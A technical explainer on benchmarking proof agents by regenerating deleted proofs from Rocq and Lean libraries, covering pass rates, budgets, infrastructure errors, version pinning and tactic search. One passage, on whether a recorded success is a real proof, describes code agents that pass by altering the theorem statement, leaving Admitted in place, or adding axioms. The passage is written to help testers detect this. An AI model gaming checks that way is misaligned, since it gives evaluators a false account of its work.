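# Benchmarking machine-learning proof agents on existing formal mathematics libraries: evaluation design and its pitfalls

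## What it means to score a proof agent on a formal library

Proof regeneration is a test for computer systems that write formal mathematical proofs. The tester takes a theorem from an existing library of machine-checked mathematics, deletes only its proof, and has the system prove it again. The system's pass rate is the share of theorems it proves. Researchers have scored systems this way since at least 2019, when a new learned system proved about one theorem in eight. By 2026, some systems proved every theorem in the test.

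### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every proof. Rocq, Lean and Isabelle are well-known examples. Mathematicians have used Rocq to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, and computer scientists have used it to build CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. According to the Rocq Prover's own history, work on it began in 1984 at the French research institute Inria. It was formerly called Coq, and many tools and datasets still have Coq in their names.

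A bug in a large program like a proof assistant could let a false theorem through. To limit that risk, designers have a small part of the program, the kernel, accept or reject every finished proof. Users seldom write for the kernel directly. They enter tactics, which are commands that close an open goal or turn it into simpler ones. As the Rocq Prover manual explains, the tactics build a "proof term", and the kernel checks that this term has the type corresponding to the theorem's statement. A faulty tactic therefore cannot make a sound kernel accept a wrong proof. Lean's reference manual describes the same design and adds that outsiders can write independent kernels to check the same proofs.

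A library is an existing body of formal definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which has 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. Isabelle's users publish in the Archive of Formal Proofs, whose *Statistics* page lists about 325,400 lemmas in 1,024 entries. (A lemma is a theorem used mainly to prove others; for a test the two are the same.) Rocq's users distribute their work as separately installed packages. In *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge*, Blaauwbroek (2024) gathered 120 packages that can be installed together and extracted 266,000 theorems from them.

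### One theorem, with and without its proof

The following Rocq theorem states that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The symbol `/\` means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

```
Theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
Proof.
  intros H.
  destruct H as [HP HQ].
  split.
  - exact HQ.
  - exact HP.
Qed.
```

Between tactics, Rocq maintains one or more proof states, each consisting of an open goal and the hypotheses available for proving it.

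| After the tactic | Hypotheses | Open goals |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | `P /\ Q -> Q /\ P` |
| `intros H` | `H : P /\ Q` | `Q /\ P` |
| `destruct H as [HP HQ]` | `HP : P`, `HQ : Q` | `Q /\ P` |
| `split` | `HP : P`, `HQ : Q` | `Q` and, separately, `P` |
| `exact HQ` | `HP : P`, `HQ : Q` | `P` |
| `exact HP` | none needed | none |

The tactic `intros` moves the assumption out of the goal and names it H. `destruct` breaks H into its two halves, `split` divides the goal into two, and each `exact` closes a goal with the hypothesis that matches it. At `Qed`, the kernel receives the assembled proof term, a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns the pair in reverse order.

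This proof needs only its own hypotheses. Most proofs also draw on the global context, which is all the definitions and theorems already available at that point in the library. The Rocq Prover's *proof mode* documentation calls it the global environment. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, a collection of Rocq projects in which a proof step had, on average, more than 10,000 of these definitions and theorems in scope. Much of the difficulty of proving a library theorem is finding the few that help.

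To turn the theorem into a test item, the tester removes everything between `Proof` and `Qed`:

```
Theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
Proof.
Admitted.
```

The command `Admitted` makes Rocq accept a statement without proof, so the file still compiles and later theorems can still rely on it. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof in each test item with `Admitted` and leaves the statement, imports, surrounding definitions and build configuration untouched. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) follows the same protocol and also cuts the agent off from the network and the project's version history, where it could have found the deleted proof.

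A proof agent is any system that tries to fill the gap without human help. It runs inside a harness, the software that assigns the task, limits the agent's resources and decides whether a proof counts. Suppose the agent writes the script above but ends the first branch with `exact HP`, which offers a proof of P where the goal is Q. Rocq rejects the script. In Kan and colleagues' set-up, the harness then returns the failing line, the error message and the goal still open, and the agent may revise its proof and try again.

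The new proof need not resemble the old one to count equally. Yang and Deng show a theorem about real numbers, (r1 − r2) · r3 = r1 · r3 − r2 · r3. Its human author proved it in four tactics by unfolding the definition of subtraction and rewriting with two earlier lemmas. Their agent proved it in two tactics, the second of which was `ring`, a built-in procedure for algebraic identities.

### The pass rate

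Let a test contain N theorems, and let the agent have a fixed budget for each. For theorem number i, the verdict v_i is 1 if the harness accepted a proof before the budget ran out, and 0 otherwise. Then

pass rate = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_N) / N.

Each proof attempt either passes or fails. An attempt that closes nine of ten goals gets no more credit than an empty file, and a complete proof gets no extra credit for elegance.

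Budgets come in different units. Yang and Deng allow 300 tactics and ten minutes per theorem. Zhou and colleagues allow thirty minutes per attempt. Kan and colleagues cap retries at thirty but set no time limit, so their agent could spend 5.8 hours on one theorem about finite automata and still pass. A verdict of 0 therefore means only that no accepted proof appeared within the budget, and a pass rate quoted without its budget is hard to interpret.

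An agent built on a language model may prove a theorem on one run and fail on the next. Many papers therefore report pass@k, which counts a theorem as proved if at least one of k independent runs proved it. The choice of k can greatly affect the score. When Zhou and colleagues ran the code agent Claude Code ten times per theorem with a weak language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, it proved 51 percent of the theorems at least once, but only 24.2 percent of the runs succeeded.

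N, the number of theorems in the denominator, needs the same care. Zhou and colleagues also ran an older prover, Cobblestone, on 100 theorems, but it could not start on 29 of them because of parser limits and mismatched source versions. It proved 38 of the other 71. They report this as 53.5 percent, the share of theorems it could attempt, but it is 38 percent of the original 100.

### Why libraries make attractive tests

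Experts wrote the statements in a library because they needed them, usually as steps towards a larger result, and nobody chose them to suit a particular agent. There are enough statements for training sets as well as tests with thousands of items. The proof assistant checks proofs without human labour.

The most useful property of a library that compiles is that every theorem in it has a proof from the material that precedes it, so an agent could in principle score 100 percent. Tests without reference proofs lack this guarantee. Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, tested an agent partly on 200 statements that verification software had generated from C programs. Earlier provers had proved 88 of them. No proof was known for the other 112, so an agent that failed on one of these may have been given an unprovable statement.

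Competition problem sets offer no such guarantee. One such set, miniF2F, consists of contest mathematics translated into formal statements, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40 percent of those statements. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that such errors are easier to catch when someone writes the formal proofs, and library theorems already have them.

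### How the agents changed

The oldest tools are symbolic. A "hammer" translates the goal into a simpler logic, passes it to external theorem provers, and rebuilds whatever they find as a proof in the proof assistant. In the late 2010s, researchers began training neural networks on human proofs to predict the next tactic, and combined these predictions with a search over possible continuations. Yang and Deng's predictor proved 12.2 percent of CoqGym's test theorems in 2019. Graph2Tac, which can also use definitions that first appear during the test, proved 26 percent of a different sample of Rocq theorems in 2024. Language models brought further gains, and in 2025 a system called Rango proved 32 percent of 10,396 theorems in CoqStoq, another collection of Rocq projects. Success rates jumped in 2026 with general code agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which software developers use for everyday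 work. On 100 CoqStoq theorems, Zhou and colleagues measured pass@10 rates of 91 to 96 percent for such agents with strong language models. Kan and colleagues used Claude Code with a harness to prove all 318 theorems of reglang, a CoqStoq project on which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. They also proved every lemma in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying concurrent programs.

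These figures come from different test sets and budgets, so they do not form a single curve, but the rise is just as steep on reglang and CoqStoq, where the comparisons use closely related material. Much of the rise seems to come from the language model. With the same test theorems and time limit, Claude Code reached 93 percent at pass@10 with DeepSeek-v4-flash, compared with 51 percent with Qwen3.5-Flash.

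### From a score to an ability

A pass rate measures how one agent performed on one set of theorems in one harness. People usually want to conclude more from it, either that the agent can prove about the same share of the theorems they care about or that it is a better prover than an agent with a lower score. These conclusions rest on six premises. Failures of some premises inflate the score relative to the agent's real ability, and failures of others lower it. These errors can cancel, so a plausible score is no evidence that the premises hold.

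1. A recorded failure is the agent's own. If the test software caused the failure, the score is too low. Blaauwbroek measured one such cause with an "oracle", a program that looks up each proof state in the dataset and suggests the tactic the human author used there. With tactics passed as text, the oracle could rebuild only 70.0 percent of some 131,000 lemmas, mainly because Rocq cannot always read back what it has printed. An agent that could do nothing except repeat the human proofs would have stopped at that figure through no fault of its own. An agent that finds other proofs can pass it.

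2. The agent has not seen the proofs. If it has, the score is too high, because the agent may be recalling proofs it could not have found. A deleted proof can reach an agent through a careless division of the library into training and test theorems. It can also sit in the public text on which a language model was trained, and deleting it from the test file does nothing about that. Zhou and colleagues therefore added theorems from a project that first appeared online five weeks after the release of the model they tested.

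3. At test time the agent has only what a user would have. This premise can fail in both directions. An agent that can read the project's version history, or lemmas that come later in the library, has help that the theorem's author lacked, and its score is too high. Restrictions have the opposite effect. Kan and colleagues forbid their agent to import further modules, and in most of their experiments Zhou and colleagues let theirs read only files inside the project. A human user faces neither limit, so any proof lost to such a rule makes the score too low.

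4. A recorded success is a proof of the stated theorem. If it is something else, the score is too high. The kernel guarantees that a proof fits the statement in front of it, but a code agent edits files, and the statement is in the file. Zhou and colleagues list three ways to make a project compile without doing the work: changing the theorem, leaving an `Admitted` in place, and adding an axiom elsewhere that supplies what is missing. A harness has to look for each of them separately.

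5. Compared agents had comparable resources and differ by more than chance. This premise concerns rankings, and its failure can favour either side. More time or more attempts raise an agent's score relative to its rival's, while luck in the choice of theorems may raise or lower it. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Codex proved 96 of 100 theorems and their own agent 95 with the same language model. One theorem is too small a margin to rank them.

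6. The tested theorems resemble the work we care about. Here the count itself may be perfectly correct and still mislead. Around 92 percent of the theorems in CoqStoq's test set have human proofs of thirty steps or fewer, so for someone who needs long proofs the score is probably too high as a forecast. For someone whose theorems are simpler than the library's, it is too low. A library theorem also comes with a finished statement and with the supporting lemmas already in place, and in new work somebody still has to find both.

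## Running thousands of proof attempts in parallel

A test on a large library can include thousands of theorems, and an agent may work on each one for minutes or hours. Testers therefore spread the attempts over many machines. A crash, an overloaded processor or the wrong package version on any of them can make an attempt fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

### The Tactician framework, step by step

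Tactician is a plugin that runs inside the Rocq proof assistant and connects it to an outside agent. Blaauwbroek describes a benchmarking framework built around Tactician that can test an agent on any package in Rocq's public package index. The tester chooses the packages, a plugin version and an agent. The run then has six steps.

1. Opam, the package manager that Rocq users rely on, works out which versions fit together. It installs a suitable version of Rocq and everything else that the chosen packages need.
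2. The framework injects the plugin into the compilation of those packages. To compile a Rocq file is to process it from top to bottom and check everything in it.
3. During this first compilation, the plugin lists the source files, the arguments that each file's compilation used, and every lemma in each file. The arguments matter because they tell the compiler where to find the file's imports.
4. The framework acquires computers, which can be anything from one laptop processor to a cluster, and copies the software environment onto them.
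5. Each machine receives a source file and compiles it again, this time in benchmark mode. Whenever the compilation reaches a lemma, a central manager (a program that keeps track of the whole run) decides whether to test the agent there. If another machine has already tested that lemma, the compilation moves on.
6. The framework keeps the lemmas of a file on one machine where it can, since every additional machine has to compile the file again. It splits files with many lemmas over several machines, so that one long file does not hold up the run.

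For each lemma, the framework records whether the agent found a proof, the tactic script, the time it took and the number of tactics it ran. It also saves the full Rocq and agent logs. Anyone can recheck the proof from the script. The number of tactics allows comparisons between fast and slow machines, and the logs help distinguish a crash from an unsuccessful search.

### Why a theorem has to stay in its place

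A Rocq statement depends on what precedes it in its file, so proof attempts can't be distributed by simply copying each statement into a separate file and sending the files to different machines. The original file's imports and notations determine what the statement's symbols mean, and the global context at that point determines which lemmas a proof may use. If an agent attempted `and_swap` at the end of its file, it could "prove" the theorem by citing `and_swap` itself, or a later theorem whose proof depends on it.

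Some lemmas change form later in the file. Rocq authors can open a section, state hypotheses once, and use them in every lemma until the section closes. When it closes, as Blaauwbroek explains, Rocq goes back to the start of the section and replays its definitions with the hypotheses built into each one. The version the human author proved is available only while the section is open.

The machine therefore has to compile the file up to the theorem before the agent can start, and this limits how much parallel work can help. Suppose a file takes C minutes to compile without any attempts and contains m lemmas, each with a limit of T minutes. If k machines share the lemmas equally and each compiles the whole file, the test takes at most about

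C + mT / k minutes,

and uses up to kC + mT minutes of processor time. Take a file that compiles in 5 minutes and has 60 lemmas with a limit of 10 minutes each. One machine needs up to 605 minutes, ten machines need 65, and sixty machines need 15. Sixty machines are only about forty times as fast as one, and they use 900 minutes of processor time where one machine would use 605. Beyond sixty machines there is nothing left to divide.

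### The cost of a full run

According to Blaauwbroek, the framework has handled more than 120,000 lemmas on over 1,000 CPUs. With a limit of ten minutes and one CPU per lemma, 120,000 attempts take at most 1.2 million minutes, or 20,000 CPU-hours, excluding recompilation. At that limit, a single CPU would need more than two years, and 1,000 CPUs would need 20 hours if they shared the work perfectly.

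The agent stops when it finds a proof, so the run takes less CPU time than if every attempt reached the limit. The reduction is small for a weak agent. If it proves a quarter of the theorems and searches until the limit on the rest, the failures alone take 15,000 CPU-hours.

Kan and colleagues proved the 4,257 lemmas of the Iris core one after another rather than in parallel, in a campaign that took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days. Their agent keeps its conversation with the language model for up to six consecutive lemmas in a file, because neighbouring lemmas often share definitions and proof ideas. If a harness sent each of those lemmas to a different machine, the agent would start each proof without the earlier conversation and might do worse.

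### The Graph2Tac study

*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) used the Tactician framework to compare several agents for Rocq. Its results are now dated, but it documents the evaluation procedure and its problems in unusual detail.

The study uses 120 packages gathered by Blaauwbroek, the largest compatible set that an automatic solver could find for Rocq 8.11. The researchers reserved some packages for testing and drew 2,000 theorems from them at random. Each agent had ten minutes per theorem and, with one exception, a single CPU. An agent on one CPU therefore needs at most 333 CPU-hours for the whole sample. For results on individual packages, the researchers drew up to 500 theorems per package and allowed five minutes each.

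The agents differed greatly in design:

- Graph2Tac, a neural network that reads definitions and proof states as graphs
- a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar proof states and reuses the tactics applied there
- a language model trained only on Rocq proofs
- CoqHammer, a hammer for Rocq
- a baseline made from Rocq's built-in automation

The main results leave out two of the test packages. One of them, hott, replaces Rocq's standard library, and CoqHammer cannot work without that library. A comparison on hott would have recorded an incompatibility as weak proving. (The other package, tlc, contains an axiom that makes every statement provable.)

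### Failures that are not the agent's

Rocq errors were common during the Graph2Tac benchmarks, and Blaauwbroek and colleagues counted every one as a failed proof attempt. They patched Rocq to fix some recurring errors, but different agents triggered different errors, and some were easier to fix than others. CoqHammer had more errors than the other agents. An error at one test theorem could also cause one at a later theorem in the same file.

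Counting infrastructure errors as failures is simple and never credits an agent with a proof it did not find, but it lowers some agents' scores more than others'. If an agent proves s of N theorems and e attempts end in infrastructure errors, its pass rate without those errors would be between s/N and (s + e)/N. For example, an agent with 500 proofs and 100 such errors on 2,000 theorems would have scored between 25 and 30 percent. If another agent proved 560 of the theorems (28 percent) with no errors, we could not tell which agent was better on this test.

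*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) measured how often software for running Lean proofs rejected correct ones. An earlier tool rejected 21.1 percent, and LeanDojo's own tool rejected 1.4 percent. If the earlier tool rejected an agent's correct proofs at the same rate, an agent that correctly proved every theorem would have scored about 79 percent.

Code agents can cause a different kind of damage, because they can run commands in the project. Kan and colleagues found that a wrongly issued build command leaves outdated compiled files throughout the project and disrupts every later attempt until a person removes them. Their harness therefore blocks build commands and file deletion. It also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, since Rocq reports no error when a tactic never finishes.

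Before an agent can try its first tactic, it may have to load a neural network or process the definitions in the global context. In the Graph2Tac study, the plot of theorems proved against time shows a different start-up time for each agent. A thirty-second delay takes up 5 percent of a ten-minute limit but half of a one-minute limit. A short limit therefore favours agents that start quickly, even if an agent that starts more slowly would prove more theorems given more time.

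**Machine load.** Most limits are set in wall-clock time, so each proof attempt gets less computation when the machine is busy. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a Lean service by checking 5,000 finished proofs on a machine with eight processors. The median check took 1.05 seconds when eight ran at once and 4.68 seconds when sixteen did, with no increase in checks completed per second.

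The verdicts stayed the same because the 150-second limit was generous. A four-second limit would have cut off more than half of the checks on the overloaded machine and fewer than half on the other. A slow machine affects proof search more than proof checking, since an unsuccessful search usually continues until the limit. On a machine four times slower, an agent explores about a quarter as much in the same ten minutes.

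Proof assistants change, and a package can keep its name while its theorems change, so two pass rates for the same package may come from quite different tests. Blaauwbroek and colleagues encountered this problem when they informally compared their agents with published results on CoqGym. The benchmarks used Rocq versions from 8.10 to 8.12. The package zorns-lemma had 149 theorems in most of the older results and 259 in theirs. They left out the package goedel because it had merged into another project, and their copy contained only 17 percent of the 606 theorems in CoqGym's version.

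### Pinning versions

The usual remedy is to pin the software by recording the exact version of every component and installing those versions for every run. Blaauwbroek and colleagues published the scripts that started each benchmark, with all parameters and the exact revision of the code. They also released the raw results: which theorems they tested, which ones each agent proved, and how much time and how many model calls and tactics each attempt took. A later researcher can compare a new agent with the old ones theorem by theorem, without running the old ones again.

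A pinned test gradually goes out of date. The Graph2Tac packages require version 8.11, while Rocq reached version 9.0.0 in March 2025, as *Docker-based CI/CD for Rocq/OCaml projects* (2025) notes. Moving a test to a newer version can break some of its proofs. Coq bench, a public service running since 2015, checks for such problems by installing every version of every stable Rocq package from scratch.

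*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) contains 613 theorems from six Lean research projects, which use four versions of Lean, and keeps each project on its own version. To run them all through one interface, Poiroux and colleagues adapted the same interaction software to 41 Lean versions by hand. Keeping each project's version avoids changing the proofs to suit the test, but agents trained on one version may write commands that another rejects.

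A language model's results can vary between runs even when the proof assistant's version is fixed. *Par for the Proof* (2026), which tests an agent that shortens existing Lean proofs, fixes the Lean versions, the source code of the test libraries and all supporting software. Its overall score is still reproducible only to within about half a point out of 100, and scores on individual problems vary by several points.

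### Separating the two kinds of failure

The best first check is to run the original human proofs through the harness before testing any agent, using the same machines, software versions and time limits that the agents will have. If a human proof fails, something is wrong with the set-up, and the tester can fix it or remove the theorem from the test for every agent.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a check of this kind for K, a framework for proving properties of programs. The researchers timed the reference proofs before setting the time limits, which were 35 seconds for most programs and 100 seconds for two slow ones. All 93 reference proofs passed, but the slowest took 54.6 seconds, so a uniform limit of 35 seconds would have rejected at least one correct proof.

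In *Kimina Lean Server*, Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025) cleaned a dataset of Lean proofs in a similar way before using it to measure speed. They removed 26 proofs that contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and three that failed to compile with their version of Lean. This left 9,419 working proofs.

Compiling the original file tests the proof assistant and the packages, but not the connection to the agent. Testing the connection requires sending the human proof through the agent's own interface, as Blaauwbroek did with the oracle. This still catches only the errors that human proofs trigger, and each Graph2Tac agent triggered errors of its own.

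The harness should therefore record whether each attempt found a proof, ran out of steps to try, reached the time limit or crashed. Only a crash is clearly an infrastructure failure. A timeout may also be one if the machine was overloaded, so the tester can repeat a sample of timed-out attempts on an idle machine and see how many now succeed. If a theorem fails after an error earlier in its file, the tester can compile the file afresh and let the agent attempt only that theorem.

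An evaluation needs a fixed rule for when an attempt may be repeated. The service that Xin and colleagues describe automatically repeats a request after a worker crash or a network error, which gives the agent no more than its original budget. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a system that allows a second attempt after a 60-second timeout. That is harmless when the task is to check a finished proof, but if an agent is still searching, a second attempt after every timeout would double its budget on the theorems it finds hardest.

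### How Lean evaluations run at scale

In 2023, Yang and colleagues modified Lean to extract training data but ran their evaluations on the unmodified version, so that their changes could not affect which proofs Lean accepted. Many later systems use the Lean REPL, a program that keeps Lean running, accepts commands or whole proofs, and returns the results. Each REPL process uses at most one processor core, so large evaluations run many processes in parallel.

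Loading Mathlib often takes longer than checking the proof. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that keeping Mathlib loaded saves about ten seconds per check. Xin and colleagues measured a median of 5.14 seconds per check when Lean was restarted each time, and 1.05 seconds when Mathlib was already in memory. An agent that spent all of its ten minutes on such checks could run about 117 with restarts and 571 with Mathlib in memory.

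Dos Santos and colleagues' Kimina server splits each file into its import lines and the rest, then looks for a process that has already loaded the same imports. Reusing these processes cut the time for their 9,419 proofs on 64 cores from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds. The server took 42 minutes 40 seconds on eight cores, so it ran a little over five times as fast with eight times as many cores.

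Reusing a process risks letting state left by one proof affect the next. AXLE, a service by Xin and colleagues, therefore handles each request in its own sandboxed process, without network access or permission to write files. On 5,000 proofs, it gave the same verdicts as the Kimina server and as Lean restarted for each proof. Isolation made AXLE's median check 0.3 seconds slower than Kimina's, but the total running times differed by less than 2 percent.

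| System | What attempts share | What it keeps ready | How it fixes versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactician framework, Blaauwbroek | The compilation of a file, if they run on the same machine | The installed packages, copied to each machine | Opam selects Rocq and the packages; the tester names the plugin and agent |
| Kimina Lean Server, Dos Santos and colleagues | A long-running Lean process | Lean with the imports loaded | The operator installs one; 4.15.0 in the published tests |
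| AXLE, Xin and colleagues | Nothing that one request has changed | Lean with Mathlib loaded | Each request names a Lean version with a matching Mathlib |

These Lean services suit competition problems better than proof regeneration. A competition problem usually fits in one file that begins by importing all of Mathlib, so thousands of attempts can share the same loaded library. If the test theorem comes from Mathlib itself, that import already contains the theorem and everything proved from it. The tester must instead load just what precedes the theorem, which differs from file to file. AXLE also accepts only a fixed set of imports in each environment. To test a theorem inside another project, someone has to build and register that project in advance.

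*LeanFlow* (2026) describes a tool that comes closer to what a library test needs. It saves Lean's state immediately before the target theorem and checks each new proof from there. This gives the agent fast feedback, but the final verdict still comes from an ordinary check of the whole file or project. *OPAL* (2026), which evaluates agents that improve existing Lean proofs, similarly separates the agent's own checks from the final one. The agent may measure its work inside a sandbox, but the official verification runs outside it, on a copy of the project rebuilt from trusted sources.

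With current code agents, proof checking may take up only a small part of the running time. In *Eureka* (2026), a public service for Lean proofs, it takes less than a tenth of a single-agent run. The language model is now a shared resource that can run short, as processors could in the older tests. A full run of *Par for the Proof*, which works on 60 problems at once, took 4 hours 19 minutes. Its instructions call for a language-model access key that no other program uses during the run.

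## Predicting steps and exploring proofs: two setups that measure different things

A tester can ask a proof agent for one tactic at a time and let other software assemble the proof, or hand over the whole theorem and wait for the result. The same model can score very differently in the two setups. Papers on proof agents report three measurements:

- Next-tactic accuracy is the share of proof states from human proofs at which the agent's first suggestion matches the human author's tactic. The agent does not have to complete a proof.
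- The pass rate of a prediction server is the share of theorems that a fixed search procedure proves by trying out the agent's suggestions.
- The pass rate of a proving client is the share of theorems that the agent proves when it runs tactics itself, sees the results and decides what to try next.

### The two interfaces in Tactician

Tactician supports both kinds of agent. Both need the global context, which is too large to send with every request. As Blaauwbroek explains, the plugin therefore sends new definitions as Rocq adds them, and the agent keeps a copy.

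A prediction server receives one proof state at a time, as text, as a graph or both, and returns a list of tactics. Tactician keeps the tree of partial proofs, runs the tactics and selects which state to send next. Rocq users can use the same server through the command `Suggest`, which displays its list of tactics, or through `synth`, which starts a search for a complete proof.

A proving client takes control when someone runs the command `Tactician Explore` inside an open proof. The plugin gives the client the current proof state as an object it can run tactics on. If a tactic works, the client receives the resulting proof states and can run tactics on those too, in any order and any number of times. Blaauwbroek's example of a typical client is a reinforcement-learning agent, which experiments with tactics and learns from the results.

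| | Prediction server | Proving client |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the search tree | Tactician | The agent |
| Rocq to agent | The global context and one proof state per request | The global context, the first proof state and the result of every tactic the agent runs |
| Agent to Rocq | A ranked list of tactics | A tactic and the state on which to run it |
| Decides when to give up | The search procedure or the time limit | The agent or the time limit |

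### How the fixed search works

Graph2Tac predicts single tactics, so Blaauwbroek and colleagues needed a search procedure to turn its predictions into proofs. They used Tactician's, a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the cheapest path through a network. Here a path is a partial proof. If the model gives a tactic the probability p, that step costs −ln p, and the cost of a path is the sum over its steps:

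cost = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ = −ln(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ).

Each tactic adds −ln p to a path's total, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. The path with the lowest total therefore has the highest product of probabilities.

Take the theorem `P \/ Q -> Q \/ P`, where `\/` means "or", and an imaginary model that makes the following suggestions.

| Proof state | Suggestion | Probability | Cost of the step | Cost of the path |
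|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `intros H` | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| After `intros H` | `left` | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| After `intros H` | `destruct H` | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| After `intros H`, `left` | `destruct H` | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| After `intros H`, `destruct H`: first goal | `auto` | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| The same: second goal | `auto` | 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.14 |

The second step that the model ranks highest, `left`, is a mistake. It commits the proof to showing Q, which does not follow from "P or Q". The right step is `destruct H`, which creates one goal for the case where P holds and another for the case where Q holds. The automatic tactic `auto` can close both.

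Plain Dijkstra search always extends the cheapest partial proof, and it has to keep all the others in memory. Tactician saves memory through iterative deepening. It sets a cost limit and explores every path within that limit, following the most probable tactic first. If it finds no proof, it starts again from the beginning with a higher limit:

new limit = old limit + 1 + the cost of adding one tactic to the leftmost path.

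Suppose the first limit is 1. The search runs `intros H` and `left`, then stops because any further step would bring the cost above 1. The leftmost path consists of those two tactics, and its next tactic costs 0.92, so the new limit is 1 + 1 + 0.92 = 2.92. In the second round, the search repeats those steps and exhausts the `left` branch up to the new limit. It then tries `destruct H` and completes the proof at a cost of 2.14. Blaauwbroek and colleagues state that the repeated work increases the running time only by a constant factor.

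### What the search adds to the score

In the example, the model's first choice was wrong at the decisive point, but the system still proved the theorem because the model also returned a second choice, `destruct H`. With only one suggestion per state, the search would never have tried it. Graph2Tac returns 256 suggestions per state. Blaauwbroek and colleagues warn that returning too few suggestions can end the search early, and that their faster models also return more. Comparisons between their models therefore partly reflect how many suggestions each one returns.

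The model's speed also matters, because a faster model lets the search try more tactics before the time limit. Blaauwbroek and colleagues' language model proved 10.5 percent of the test theorems on a single CPU and 14.8 percent with a graphics processor, although the faster hardware did not improve its predictions.

The researchers also plotted theorems proved against the number of calls to the model, to separate speed from the quality of the suggestions. Per call, the language model did about as well as a version of Graph2Tac without its component for new definitions. When compared by time, that version of Graph2Tac did better, proving 17.5 percent of the theorems within ten minutes.

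The search procedure can also change between studies. An earlier version of Tactician used "diagonal" search, which explores the branch below each suggestion one layer deeper than the branch below the next one. This search uses only the order of the suggestions, so it runs the same way whether the model is nearly certain of its first choice or almost undecided. The same predictor may therefore have different pass rates in two studies because the search procedures differ.

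### Why accuracy is a poor stand-in for proving

Testers like next-tactic accuracy because it takes little compute to measure. They compare predictions with recorded proofs and don't need to run a search. Training curves usually show a similar metric. If next-tactic accuracy tracked proving ability, it could replace the pass rate, which takes much more compute.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the same Graph2Tac model, one after 27 epochs (passes through the training data) and one after 247.

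| Training | Time | Next-tactic accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 epochs | 2 days | 49.7% | 26.7% |
| 247 epochs | 20 days | 56.7% | 26.1% |

The 18 extra days of training raised accuracy by seven points but barely changed the pass rate. The 0.6-point difference in pass rate is too small to show that the longer training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. This may be partly because accuracy was measured on a validation set and the pass rate on the test packages, so the model may have improved mainly on material like the validation set.

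Another reason is that accuracy counts many good steps as errors. In the proof of `and_swap`, the human author reached the goal `Q /\ P` with the hypothesis `H : P /\ Q` and wrote `destruct H as [HP HQ]`. An agent could instead begin with `split` and take `H` apart later, or finish the proof at once with `tauto`, a built-in procedure for propositional logic. The accuracy test would mark both as wrong, although `tauto` is arguably better than the human step. If the test compares raw text, even a different name for a hypothesis can prevent a match. Graph2Tac's data avoids much of this naming problem because it represents hypotheses without names.

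Accuracy also averages over steps, while a proof needs every step to work. Two agents could each predict 40 of the 50 steps correctly in ten five-step proofs, an accuracy of 80 percent. The first might make all ten of its errors in two proofs, while the second makes one error in every proof. If each agent used only its first choices and any error made the proof fail, the first would prove eight theorems and the second none.

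An agent that searches can recover from wrong predictions, so it can also prove more theorems than its prediction accuracy suggests. In *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant*, Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers (2020) tested nearest-neighbour predictors on Rocq's standard library. When the predictors could not learn from earlier steps of the same proof, their first suggestion matched the human tactic 17.7 percent of the time. Half of the human proofs had at most five tactics. If steps were independent, an agent with that accuracy that always followed its first suggestion would reproduce a five-step proof about once in 5,800 tries. With a search and 40 seconds per lemma, the best single configuration proved 34.0 percent of the library.

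That configuration used an approximate method of finding similar proof states, and its predictions were about 15 percent worse than those of the exhaustive method. But it could make about a thousand predictions per second, while an exhaustive lookup in the largest file took hundreds of milliseconds. The best exhaustive configuration proved 32.0 percent, so choosing between the methods by accuracy would have meant picking the one that proved less.

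The same study shows that accuracy can rise for an uninteresting reason. When the predictors could also learn from earlier steps of the current proof, their accuracy rose to 23.4 percent, but a trivial rule that ranked tactics by how recently they had been used did not do much worse.

Accuracy also covers only the states that human authors passed through. A search that follows a wrong suggestion reaches states that occur in no human proof, and a useful predictor has to handle those too.

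### Proofs that an interface cannot carry

An agent can also fail because it cannot communicate a good step to the proof assistant. Blaauwbroek's oracle, which replays the human proofs, proved 70.0 percent of the lemmas with tactics in text form but only 28.4 percent with tactics in graph form. On the 11,000 lemmas of Rocq's standard library, which uses fewer advanced features, the figures were 96.0 and 47.8 percent.

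The main limitation of the graph form is that a tactic's argument must be an existing hypothesis or definition. For example, a human proof might use `exists (n + 1)` to show that a suitable number exists. Because `n + 1` is neither a hypothesis nor a definition, the graph oracle cannot pass this tactic on and the replay fails.

The theorem may still be provable through the same interface. The tactic `eexists` needs no argument and leaves the number open for later steps to determine, so an agent that used it would succeed where the oracle had failed. Because a successful replay shows that a theorem is provable through the interface, while a failed replay rules out only one proof, the 28.4 percent is a lower bound on what an agent could prove in graph form.

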